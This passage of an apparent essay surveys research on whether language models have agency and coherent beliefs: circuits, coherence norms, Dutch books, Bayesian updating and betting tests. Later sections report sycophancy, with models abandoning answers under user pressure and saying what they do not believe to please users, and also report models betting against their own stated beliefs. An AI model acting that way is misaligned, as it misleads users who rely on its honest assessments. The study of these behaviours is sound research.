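The remaining criterion, mechanism, has the advantage that researchers can find the count by experiment. Sun and Toneva developed a way to estimate whether two networks follow the same procedure without first working out what the procedure is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, and then compare internal states. The score is close to 1 if a network is as similar to the other network as it is to its own variants, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants. They tested the method on networks they had built to solve a puzzle in six known ways. The four solutions that sorted a list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with the two that used counting.

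They then compared GPT-2's next-token prediction with its ability to identify parts of speech, which they prompted with examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". Across all tokens in 100 sentences from the web, the score was 0.48. The score was clearly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, which all depend heavily on grammar. Prepositions and articles such as "the" were no different from the average.

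The objective and the format were the same for all these tokens, but GPT-2 seems to have predicted some of them in a more grammatical way than others. This is modest evidence against the idea that GPT-2 uses a single procedure to predict the next token. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model, and the score measures how similar internal states are, not whether the procedures are the same.

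Other researchers look for *circuits*, the parts of a network and the connections between them that contribute most to its performance on a given task. They find a circuit by estimating how much the output would change if each part or connection behaved differently. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The models used similar circuits to work out "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different circuits to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words. The similarity between circuits therefore depended more on the ability that the tasks required than on their format.

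Circuits for language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", were largely separate from those for arithmetic. More surprisingly, the circuit for saying which part of a sum to calculate first was not reliably part of the circuit for doing the sum, although a school textbook would treat the first task as a step in the second. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may skip that step and calculate in some other way, so a person's list of subtasks may not match what the network does.

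De Varda and colleagues found that models whose circuit for sums in English words overlapped more with their circuit for digits were also better at the sums in words, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. The correlation was weaker for Spanish, and for Italian it could have been due to chance. Models almost always got a sum in words wrong when they barely used their digit circuit, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did use it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly found a small core of neurons, the individual units of a network, that models used for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. Neurons outside that core were more specific to one format.

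### Removing abilities separately

Separate circuits suggest separate abilities, but a more direct test is to switch off the neurons for one ability and see which other abilities get worse. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test on six models, using tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Switching off the neurons that mattered for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other areas. These models made grammatical mistakes but reasoned mostly as before, while models without their neurons for physical reasoning wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. Similarly, Kisako and colleagues cite patients who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage but could still do arithmetic with nested expressions.

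These separate abilities can still be correlated across models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 tests. On the eight tests with enough data to compare, models that did well on one test tended to do well on all the others. On five tests that 19 of the models had taken, a single score per model accounted for 90% of the variation. The figure for human intelligence tests is usually 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, which found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73.

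These results would be expected whether or not one general ability lay behind all the scores. Krakauer points out that newer models tend to be better at everything and that developers train them on much the same text. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together, because both increase with age rather than because one mechanism produces both. The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the tests, the single score accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but for only 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, though the second figure comes from just four models. Correlations across models are therefore poor evidence about how many mechanisms any one model contains.

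Even experiments inside a model give different counts depending on the size of the parts they examine. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They first switched off large components, which were whole blocks of thousands of neurons and the *attention heads* that move information from one part of the text to another. Switching off the components important for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off those important for another task. When they switched off individual neurons instead, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of finding the important parts gave differences of 5.4 points for large components and 26.8 for neurons.

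At the larger scale, unrelated tasks look almost like one task. Li and Subramani warn that two tasks may both need a component because the network needs it for everything, which would not show that the tasks share a procedure. At the smaller scale, even examples of the same task differ. In a typical example, only about 4% of the important neurons recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 89% of the large components. If using different neurons were enough to make two tasks different, adding 36 and 59 might be a different task from adding 41 and 27.

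None of these studies compared the French sentence, the sum and the lighthouse story, but together they suggest that the sum would depend mostly on neurons the other two don't need. The translation and the story would probably share many neurons for grammar. The translation might also have its own attention heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that translation tasks often do, and that models reuse 73% of a task's heads when someone requests it in a different way. Counting by mechanism therefore gives roughly two or three overlapping tasks if we compare the neurons and attention heads that matter for particular abilities, and close to one if we compare whole blocks.

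## Whether handling many tasks or resolving contradictions shows agency

The number of tasks a model does, however we count them, doesn't make it an agent, just as having many uses doesn't make a spreadsheet one. People who see agency in language models often also point out that when beliefs, goals or instructions conflict, a model sometimes resolves the conflict instead of carrying on with both sides.

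### Doing tasks and choosing between them

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as varying in degree along seven dimensions. To some extent, an agent can represent its surroundings and its options, have goals, estimate the expected value of each option, choose on that basis, plan ahead, learn from surprises, and do all this without outside control. The number of tasks a system can do is not one of these dimensions. A program that recognises thousands of kinds of object in photographs is not usually considered an agent, because it only categorises. A sponge larva can do very little, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, so Chai and Railton allow it a low degree of agency.

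A language model can switch from translating to summarising just because its prompt changed. It needs to choose between tasks only when they compete. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report by noon and to check every figure first, but the checking will take until two. Skill at sending and checking doesn't determine which to do, so the assistant also needs some ranking of the two aims.

An engineer can easily build a fixed ranking into a machine, such as a lift that ignores its passengers' buttons when the fire alarm rings. A choice that depended on the consequences would be better evidence of agency. Suppose that sending the report on time is worth 10 points, checking it and sending it late is worth 4, and an error subtracts 50. If the chance of an error is $q$, sending the report unchecked is worth $10-50q$ on average. An agent with these values should send it unchecked if $q$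 is 5%, check it if $q$ is 20%, and switch at 12%. The values could come from the user. Chai and Railton note that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems. But an employee who applies a manager's priorities to a new situation is still making a choice.

### Conflicts between beliefs, goals and instructions

Two beliefs conflict when they can't both be true. If the assistant has one record that the report is due on Monday and another that it is due on Tuesday, at least one is wrong, and evidence should decide which to give up. Goals conflict because of circumstances. The assistant can be both punctual and accurate on most days, and two more hours would let it be both now, so resolving the conflict means ranking the goals rather than abandoning one. Instructions conflict when people ask for incompatible things, as when a company tells its chatbot to reply only in French and a customer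 asks for English. The chatbot can settle this by ranking the people, without preferring either language.

Much ordinary software also resolves contradictions. A database can reject a second date of birth for the same person, and a logic program can find which of a thousand statements cannot all be true, but neither has aims. How a system handles conflicting goals is therefore better evidence about whether it has aims than how it handles conflicting beliefs, which is mainly evidence about whether it has beliefs. Conflicting instructions are the weakest test, since a system can pass it by following a rule such as "the company outranks the customer".

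### Sixty texts against forty

The main argument from contradictions is that a model must be doing more than predicting if it gives one settled view after training on text that contradicts itself, as language models' training text does. A system that only predicts text should reproduce both sides of a dispute, whereas a system with beliefs has to take a side.

For example, let $p$ be the claim that the Romans built a certain bridge, and suppose that 60% of the texts that discuss the question assert $p$ and 40% deny it. A good predictor that is asked whether $p$ is true, with no other clues, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. If a program draws answers at random from these probabilities, two separate conversations contradict each other 48% of the time.

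Training on this text penalises a model for settling the question. The predictor's average loss on the answer is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.67.$$

A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 1.85, even if the Romans did build the bridge.

A settled view can still be uncertain. A historian who has read all the texts might reasonably be 60% confident that $p$ is true and answer "probably" every time. The historian's bets would differ from the predictor's. With a credence of 0.6, the historian should always accept a bet that pays off on average if $p$ is more than one-third likely, and always refuse one that pays off on average only if $p$ is more than 80% likely. If 60% of authors in the training text are sure that $p$ is true and the rest are sure it is false, a predictor that imitates a random author accepts each bet 60% of the time.

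A constant answer can also be misleading. If the program always picks the likeliest token, the predictor answers "yes" in all 100 conversations, although its probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4. Anyone who uses repeated answers as evidence of belief therefore has to know how the program picks its tokens.

### A predictor that infers the author

The main argument assumes that a predictor treats each sentence as a fresh draw from all the text on the subject. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why a good predictor would not. He imagines an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Most of the articles are coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not. To predict the end of an article, a model has to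 infer from the beginning which kind of author is writing. A small network that Andreas trained on such articles did this, and each kind of author accounted for roughly a third of the articles it generated.

The same applies to false or eccentric claims. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction depends on what else a person who thinks this would believe. The model should continue in that person's voice, and its consistency over the next page is not evidence that it believes anything about rutabagas.

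In the bridge example, suppose a document contains ten statements that each depend on whether the Romans built the bridge. If a predictor drew each one independently, the chance that all ten would agree is $0.6^{10}+0.4^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so agreement is strong evidence against independent draws. But it doesn't distinguish a believer from a predictor that has inferred a consistent author, because both would produce agreement almost every time. Ten separate conversations with no shared clues are a better test. The predictor would again give ten matching answers only 0.6% of the time, while a believer would always give them, so a perfect match favours belief by about 160 to 1.

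The wording has to vary too, because it is a clue to the author. People who ask "Which legion built the bridge?" and people who ask "Who made up the Roman bridge story?" tend to write for different audiences. A predictor's answers should change with these clues, while a believer's answers to both questions should reflect the same view of the bridge's history.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. They ask a model about the same case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets. From some of the answers, they infer a single number between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and use it to predict the other answers. They also require the chance of choosing an action to move in only one direction as that number rises. Without such restrictions, the test would be uninformative because one number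 could encode any pattern of behaviour.

A model could still pass a test of consistency across contexts and wordings without the network itself having a belief. Post-training may make almost every conversation look like the work of one helpful assistant, and a predictor that inferred the same author every time would then give the same answers every time. Andreas thinks we shouldn't expect a network trained on text by authors who disagree to hold a belief about any claim, and that beliefs belong only to the individual characters it models. Passing the test rules out a predictor that infers a new author for each conversation, but not one that always infers the same author.

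### When inconsistency is a fault

Hofweber and colleagues ask which systems ought to be consistent. No standard of rationality applies to a toaster, so it is neither rational nor irrational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't has broken a *coherence norm*, a requirement that beliefs fit together.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model is like the toaster in this respect. Its internal states aim at matching text rather than at truth, and since the text is inconsistent, demanding consistency would mean demanding that the model learn the text badly. They think the demand for consistency does apply to a model that developers have tuned for truthfulness, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. It also applies to people, because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. People learn a great deal from conflicting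 testimony too, but the reply is that this testimony is still evidence about one coherent world. Much of the text on the web is also evidence about that world, so their distinction has to rest on what a system aims at, not on how messy its evidence is.

Some coherence norms concern credences, and a language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to claims. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and looking at the probabilities of the possible replies. Let $\mathrm{as}(p)$ be the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and $\mathrm{ds}(p)$ the total for all replies that dissent. The model's credence is

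$$\mathrm{cr}(p)=\frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p)+\mathrm{ds}(p)}.$$

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.45, other forms of assent 0.03, "no" 0.25 and other forms of dissent 0.07. The remaining 0.20 goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot comment". Then $\mathrm{as}(p)$ is 0.48, $\mathrm{ds}(p)$ is 0.32, and the credence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. Using the probability of "yes" alone would give 0.45, which suggests doubt even though assent is more probable than dissent. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, which Hofweber and colleagues accept as a practical approximation.

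The formula calculates a credence from a model's answers, so it fails if those answers are dishonest. It also can't show that the model has beliefs, because a pure predictor trained on the bridge texts would get a credence of 0.6 too, and that number would only reflect what people have written.

The formula doesn't require a model's credences in $p$ and in its negation to add up to 1. In the bridge example, they do add up to 1, at 0.6 and 0.4, if every author is self-consistent and both questions call up the same mix of authors. Disagreement between authors is therefore not enough to make credences incoherent, but authors who contradict themselves can make them so. In Andreas's encyclopedia, suppose a third of the authors assert $p$, a third deny it, and a third accept both $p$ and its negation. Two thirds would say yes to "Is $p$ true?" and two thirds would say yes to "Is $p$ false?", so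 an accurate predictor would have a credence of 0.67 in both $p$ and its negation.

A system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid such credences. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 2/3 in both $p$ and its negation score $(1/3)^2+(2/3)^2$, or about 0.56, whether or not $p$ is true. Lowering both credences to 1/2 reduces the score to 0.50, so they become more accurate in either case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the facts are.

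Most models in use have had both kinds of training, which makes their contradictions hard to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational, or it may have learned contradictory text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these explanations apart requires training a model on text whose consistency the researchers control.

### The likeliest answer and the best action

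Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that picking answers by their probability can produce incoherent answers, even if a model's token probabilities fit together perfectly. Contradictory data is therefore not the only cause of the problem.

Suppose horses A and B are in the same race, so at most one can win. A model is unsure which of three assessments of the race is right. Each assessment is coherent, and the model's probabilities for its answers match its confidence in them.

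| Assessment | Model's confidence | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When someone asks about A in one conversation and B in another, the likeliest answers come from the first assessment. When a third conversation asks about either horse winning, the likeliest answer is 30%, because the other two assessments both give that figure and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the first assessment's 0.4. The model's answers are then 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for either horse winning. A person in the same position could average the three assessments and get figures that add up.

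These answers would cost the model money. Suppose each bet pays $100 if it wins, and the model trades at its stated odds. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet that A or B will win for $30. It has spent $40 more than it received. If A or B wins, the model collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. The model loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

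A similar problem arises with preferences. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Asked to choose between A and B, it picks A, because the rankings that favour A have a total probability of 0.6. For the same reason, it picks B over C and C over A. Someone could then charge it a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, after which it would have A again but would have paid three fees. Committees that vote by majority can have the same circular preferences even when every member has a consistent ranking.

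According to Goldstein, this happens because finding the most likely description of a choice is a different calculation from finding the best choice. A next-token predictor uses probabilities in place of values. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities, but the expected value of getting one or the other is a weighted average. For example, if A has a probability of 0.3 and is worth 10, and B has a probability of 0.4 and is worth 20, the probability of getting one or the other is 0.7, and the expected value is about 15.7.

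The examples are correct, but they don't establish the "never" in the title. When the model always gives the most likely answer, the examples require substantial uncertainty. A ranking with a probability above one half would win every comparison, so the choices would be consistent. When a program samples answers at random, any uncertainty can make the choices inconsistent, but perhaps not often. If a model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.99 and the reverse ranking 0.01, three independent choices form a circle about 1% of the time.

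Goldstein replies that training keeps token probabilities spread out, because text about likelihoods and preferences varies as much as any other text. That is a good reason to expect spread-out probabilities from a pre-trained model. Goldstein sets post-training aside as irrelevant, but rewards can concentrate probability on a few answers. A model that developers reward for accurate forecasts could work out the average of 21% and then give that answer a probability close to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that people can exploit language models with Dutch books and cycles of trades, but also that interventions can change how models behave. These inconsistencies therefore don't seem to be simply a fixed consequence of the models' design.

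Goldstein also accepts that the problem can disappear within a single conversation. If the conversation already includes the model's answers of 30% for A and 40% for B, a good prediction for "A or B" is 70%. This applies Andreas's point about documents to choices. Each conversation might contain a coherent agent that lasts only until the conversation ends. Goldstein compares this agent to a person whose bets are coherent only while they remember their earlier ones, and leaves open whether such a person has rational beliefs.

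Alternatively, the network might have coherent internal credences and values that its answers don't reveal. Goldstein grants that a network could in principle calculate the value of each option and set its token probabilities accordingly. But as long as the answers remain incoherent, Goldstein doubts that the internal states function as beliefs, since beliefs should help to produce coherent action.

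People have inconsistent preferences too. Goldstein thinks their case is different because we can explain most human behaviour as the pursuit of goals, disturbed by noise or particular biases, whereas a language model's outputs are better explained by its token probabilities. This comparison seems unfair, because human behaviour also follows the firing of neurons, and we don't treat that as a rival to explanations in terms of beliefs. The token probabilities also need explaining, and a stable set of beliefs and goals might explain them.

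### Three accounts of belief

How much this matters depends on what a belief is. In the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, host Daniel Filan and Hase, who worked on the paper about coherence norms, compare several answers.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one of them the *intentional stance*. When someone has moved Sally's egg while she was out, we predict that she will look where she left it, because we assume she wants the egg and believes it is still there. On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way has beliefs, including animals and robots. Contradictions count against a system because they make it harder to predict. A model that settles on one view of the bridge across many contexts is easier to predict, so there is more reason to say it holds that belief, whatever is happening inside it. In a blog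 post, Wilder adds that the explanation must also use beliefs that a reasonable agent would have in that situation, because we can explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires.

On this account, people who contradict themselves still have beliefs, because treating them as roughly rational usually works. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's answers also change with how a question is framed and break the rules of probability. Anyone who cites such lapses to deny that a model has beliefs has to show that the model's lapses are more frequent or more damaging than people's.

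Hase prefers the view that beliefs aim at truth. On this view, it matters why a system settled a contradiction. If a chatbot settles on the Romans as the bridge's builders because raters like confident answers, it has removed the inconsistency without forming a belief. A person with contradictory beliefs has made a mistake, and only something supposed to get the facts right can make that kind of mistake. So a contradiction can't by itself show that a system has no beliefs.

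Filan suggests a third view, that beliefs are whatever combines with desires to produce behaviour. On this view, snow has no beliefs about the animals that left tracks in it, because it doesn't use the information to get anything. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker similarly defined belief and desire together: roughly, to believe $p$ is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if $p$ were true. Suppose a model has conflicting reports about whether a bridge is closed and concludes that it is. If it then plans a delivery route over the bridge, the conclusion has affected only its answer about the bridge. If it finds another route, warns the driver and allows more time, the conclusion is functioning as a belief. The same test applies to people who say one thing and consistently act on another.

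Hase objects that human minds distort beliefs to serve goals, and thinks that a system's behaviour is easier to predict when it keeps beliefs and goals separate. Filan asks why aiming at truth should matter to someone who only wants to understand what a model will do. Filan's account seems sufficient for that purpose, and it is the most closely connected to agency because it requires desires as well as beliefs. The truth account requires no desires, so a forecasting system could have perfectly consistent beliefs, in Hase's sense, and no preference about anything it forecasts.

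Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), apply a similar division to current systems. They think language models have internal representations of the world, but that it remains open whether models act on them in the way beliefs and desires require. Some of the best evidence that models do comes from coding agents, which break a large job into steps, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, each session normally starts afresh, and the agents' behaviour reflects pre-training, post-training and several layers of instructions with no clear ranking among them. An agent can therefore pursue one goal skilfully for hours without having a stable way to choose between two goals.

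Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent, so a session that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another session is writing. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This second reply could excuse any inconsistency unless it also predicts which answer each user will get. A desire to please would explain why the model tells an enthusiast that the Romans built a bridge and tells a sceptic that they didn't, but not why its answer changes because of a comma that no user cares about.

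## What experiments on contradictions and goals have found

How consistent a language model looks depends heavily on what researchers ask it to keep consistent. The simplest test is to ask the same question repeatedly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain contradictory answers. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow material often did, for example by taking incompatible positions on AI safety. Leading models therefore do not imitate a new author in each conversation, though they could still be predictors that always write as the same assistant.

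A model could give consistent answers without responding to evidence, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading every time. Other experiments therefore test whether a model changes its answers when the evidence changes, and whether it acts on those answers.

### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether evidence shifts a model's probabilities as far as Bayes' rule requires. In one example, the model completes "My favourite author is" with either "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured the probability of each name without the evidence, the probability of each name after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence after each name. They used a separate run of the model for each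 measurement. For two names $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they compared

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}\quad\text{with}\quad\Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

Suppose Shakespeare starts out twice as probable as Austen, and the sentence about social observers is six times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. By Bayes' rule, Austen should then be three times as probable as Shakespeare, so the expected update in log odds is $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. If the model only moves to even odds, its observed update is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

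The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. It was above zero for every model and rose with model size. In the Llama 3 family, it went from 0.66 for a model with 1.2 billion weights to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.91. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, but its rise during training was not statistically significant.

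A correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved 40% of the right distance would score a perfect 1. The real models did move too little, with observed updates that grew only about 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as the expected ones. The updates went in the right direction 64–76% of the time. Imran and colleagues had considered measuring the average error instead, but a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score even though it learned nothing. They suspect that an error-based measure explains why Fluri and colleagues earlier found no improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

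On a poster about the study, Imran and colleagues say their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely phrases without grasping what they mean. The results suggest that larger models connect a taste in books with the authors who satisfy it. But all the models, which had at most about 15 billion weights, were only pre-trained, so their coherence came from training on next-token prediction. That makes sense if people who like Austen also tend to say that they like social observers, whichever they say first. To predict such people well, a model has to update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Similarly, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that Mistral models fine-tuned to follow instructions were about as logically coherent as their pre-trained versions.

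Post-trained models did badly on a related test in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025). The researchers gave seven models some of the measurements from each of 767 medical records and asked whether the person would be classified as diabetic. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those measurements were with and without diabetes, and used the replies to calculate what the second answer should have been.

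The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, typically differed from the calculated answer by about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 50. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the real diagnosis less well in its second answer than in its first, despite having more information.

Part of this inconsistency may come from the method. Models had to reply "T" or "F", and the researchers treated the probability of "T" as the model's credence. A model with 60% credence in diabetes might still put 95% of its probability on "T", because "T" is the better answer. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor techniques for measuring confidence may cause some of the inconsistencies. Next-token prediction alone could also cause them, because the three kinds of question may have inconsistent answers in the training text. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths,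 2024) reports that models' judgments break the rules of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people's, and proposes an explanation based on next-token prediction.

### Answering the same question again and again

If you expect to be 70% sure of something tomorrow, you have reason to be 70% sure of it today. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied this principle to a model that answers one multiple-choice question many times in a row and can see its earlier answers. Let $\theta_n$ be the model's probabilities for its next answer after $n$ answers. No new evidence arrives, so its expected later probabilities should equal its present ones:

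$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k}\mid A_1,\dots,A_n]=\theta_n.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, both fine-tuned to follow instructions. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given in separate conversations. The drift also shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

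The drift lowered accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers judged it by a long run of answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt included five earlier answers. But greater consistency did not always make the model's confidence more accurate.

Drift does not break the laws of probability. A next-token model can coherently assign different probabilities to the second and seventh items in a list, and one that misclassified the exercise as a list of random letters would drift towards an even mix. Stability is not evidence of belief. Suppose an urn holds three balls marked A and two marked B, and someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another with the same letter. The chance of A is 0.6 on the first draw, and its expected value on the second is $0.6\times\tfrac{4}{6}+0.4\times\tfrac{3}{6}$, which is also 0.6.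 The chance of A is therefore a martingale, even though an urn has no beliefs. A model that copied its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would pass a martingale test for the same reason.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation gets longer. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct, because otherwise a model that is bad at the task can look inconsistent. Larger size alone did not improve consistency. Further pre-training on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors. Further pre-training is still training to predict text, so the improvement doesn't require an aim beyond prediction. The finding about size also limits what one can conclude from the trend with size that Imran and colleagues found,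 because a larger model can be better at updating on a sentence without keeping its beliefs more consistent through a conversation.

### Betting against a stated belief

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their beliefs. They asked each model how likely the events were in 366 questions that had opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after the models' training data ended. Separately, they gave each model $100, told it the market's odds, and asked it to bet according to its own estimate.

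One version asked models to maximise the logarithm of their money. If a model gives an event a probability $p$ and the market gives it a lower probability $m$, the best bet on the event is then a fraction

$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of the money. With $p=0.554$ and $m=0.454$, that is $18.30. Most models' bets were further from the best bets for their stated beliefs than if they had never bet at all.

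Models might be bad at working out how much to bet, so the researchers also checked which side they chose. No model chose the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Yet GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market offered the wrong odds, which shows that they understood the task. Models also mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed what they were supposed to maximise. Their bets were therefore fairly consistent with one another but not with the probabilities they had given.

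A predictor would be expected to do this if a question about the future and a trading exercise call up different kinds of text, but a system with beliefs could do it too. Only the betting prompt included the market's odds, and it told the model to form its own estimate. A sensible forecaster would take the odds into account, and if its new estimate was close to them, a small error could change which side it bet on.

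Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion using decision problems in which a model must act without knowing which of two possible states of the world is real. The models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the beliefs that best explained their actions, especially for highly capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that someone can act on their stated beliefs even if those beliefs break the rules of probability. A model could therefore fail the diabetes test and still pass a betting test.

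### Giving in and changing one's mind

Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend their answers more often when they are more confident, after a user says "you're wrong". On their scale, 1 means that greater confidence always goes with more frequent defence, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions, which means it tended to abandon its answers more often when it was more confident.

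These challenges contained no information about whether the user was likely to be right. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) added that information. In its puzzles, one of two states is true, and the prompt gives clues with stated strengths, so anyone can calculate the correct probability. The user then disagrees with the model. The prompt describes the user as a reliable witness in some versions and as no better than chance in others.

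Suppose the clues favour red over blue by 3 to 1, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says "blue". The witness's statement favours blue by 9 to 1, so the model should now favour blue by 3 to 1. If the witness is right only half the time, the same statement should leave the model's odds at 3 to 1 for red.

Yang and Yeung first tested two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, one with seven billion weights and one with three billion. The table shows how often each model changed its original answer.

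| What the prompt added or changed | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Style or the user's prestige | 0% | 0% |
| Clues that pointed the other way | 98% | 92% |
| Pressure without evidence | 77% | 91% |
| Disagreement from a reliable witness | 60% | 92% |
| Disagreement from a witness no better than chance | 54% | 92% |

The models responded well to changed clues, but the witness's reliability made almost no difference. They therefore stopped contradicting the user in many cases where the evidence gave them no reason to. Pure prediction could explain this, because people in written conversations often give in when someone insists, but so could a trained preference for agreeing with users.

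The researchers also ran the larger model on a copy of the prompt without the pressure, recorded the internal states involved in reporting the answer, and inserted them into the run with the pressure. The model then resisted pressure 100% of the time, up from 28%, and updated correctly on evidence 100% of the time, up from 88%. A model that they had trained only to resist pressure also did so every time, but it updated on evidence just 1% of the time.

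Yang and Yeung think the model keeps its original belief under pressure and changes only its report. The intervention doesn't quite establish this, because the inserted states come from a second run without pressure. A small trained component that didn't need this second run raised resistance to only 73%. The method also worked on ordinary questions in models from three families, but none of the models had more than eight billion weights.

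### An instruction against a pattern

Following an instruction and continuing a pattern usually produce the same text. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested cases where the two conflict. In one version, a user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but the researchers have filled in up to 50 earlier assistant replies with "EU". A predictor that used only those replies would write "EU" again.

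On average, the 13 models followed such instructions 27% of the time, and 43% of the time when the instruction was a real task, such as translating into Russian after a series of French translations. On the fixed answers, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1%. Models' rates had no clear relation to their scores on general benchmarks. Letting models reason first raised the rate from 17% to about 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes 4, although Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but then continued the pattern.

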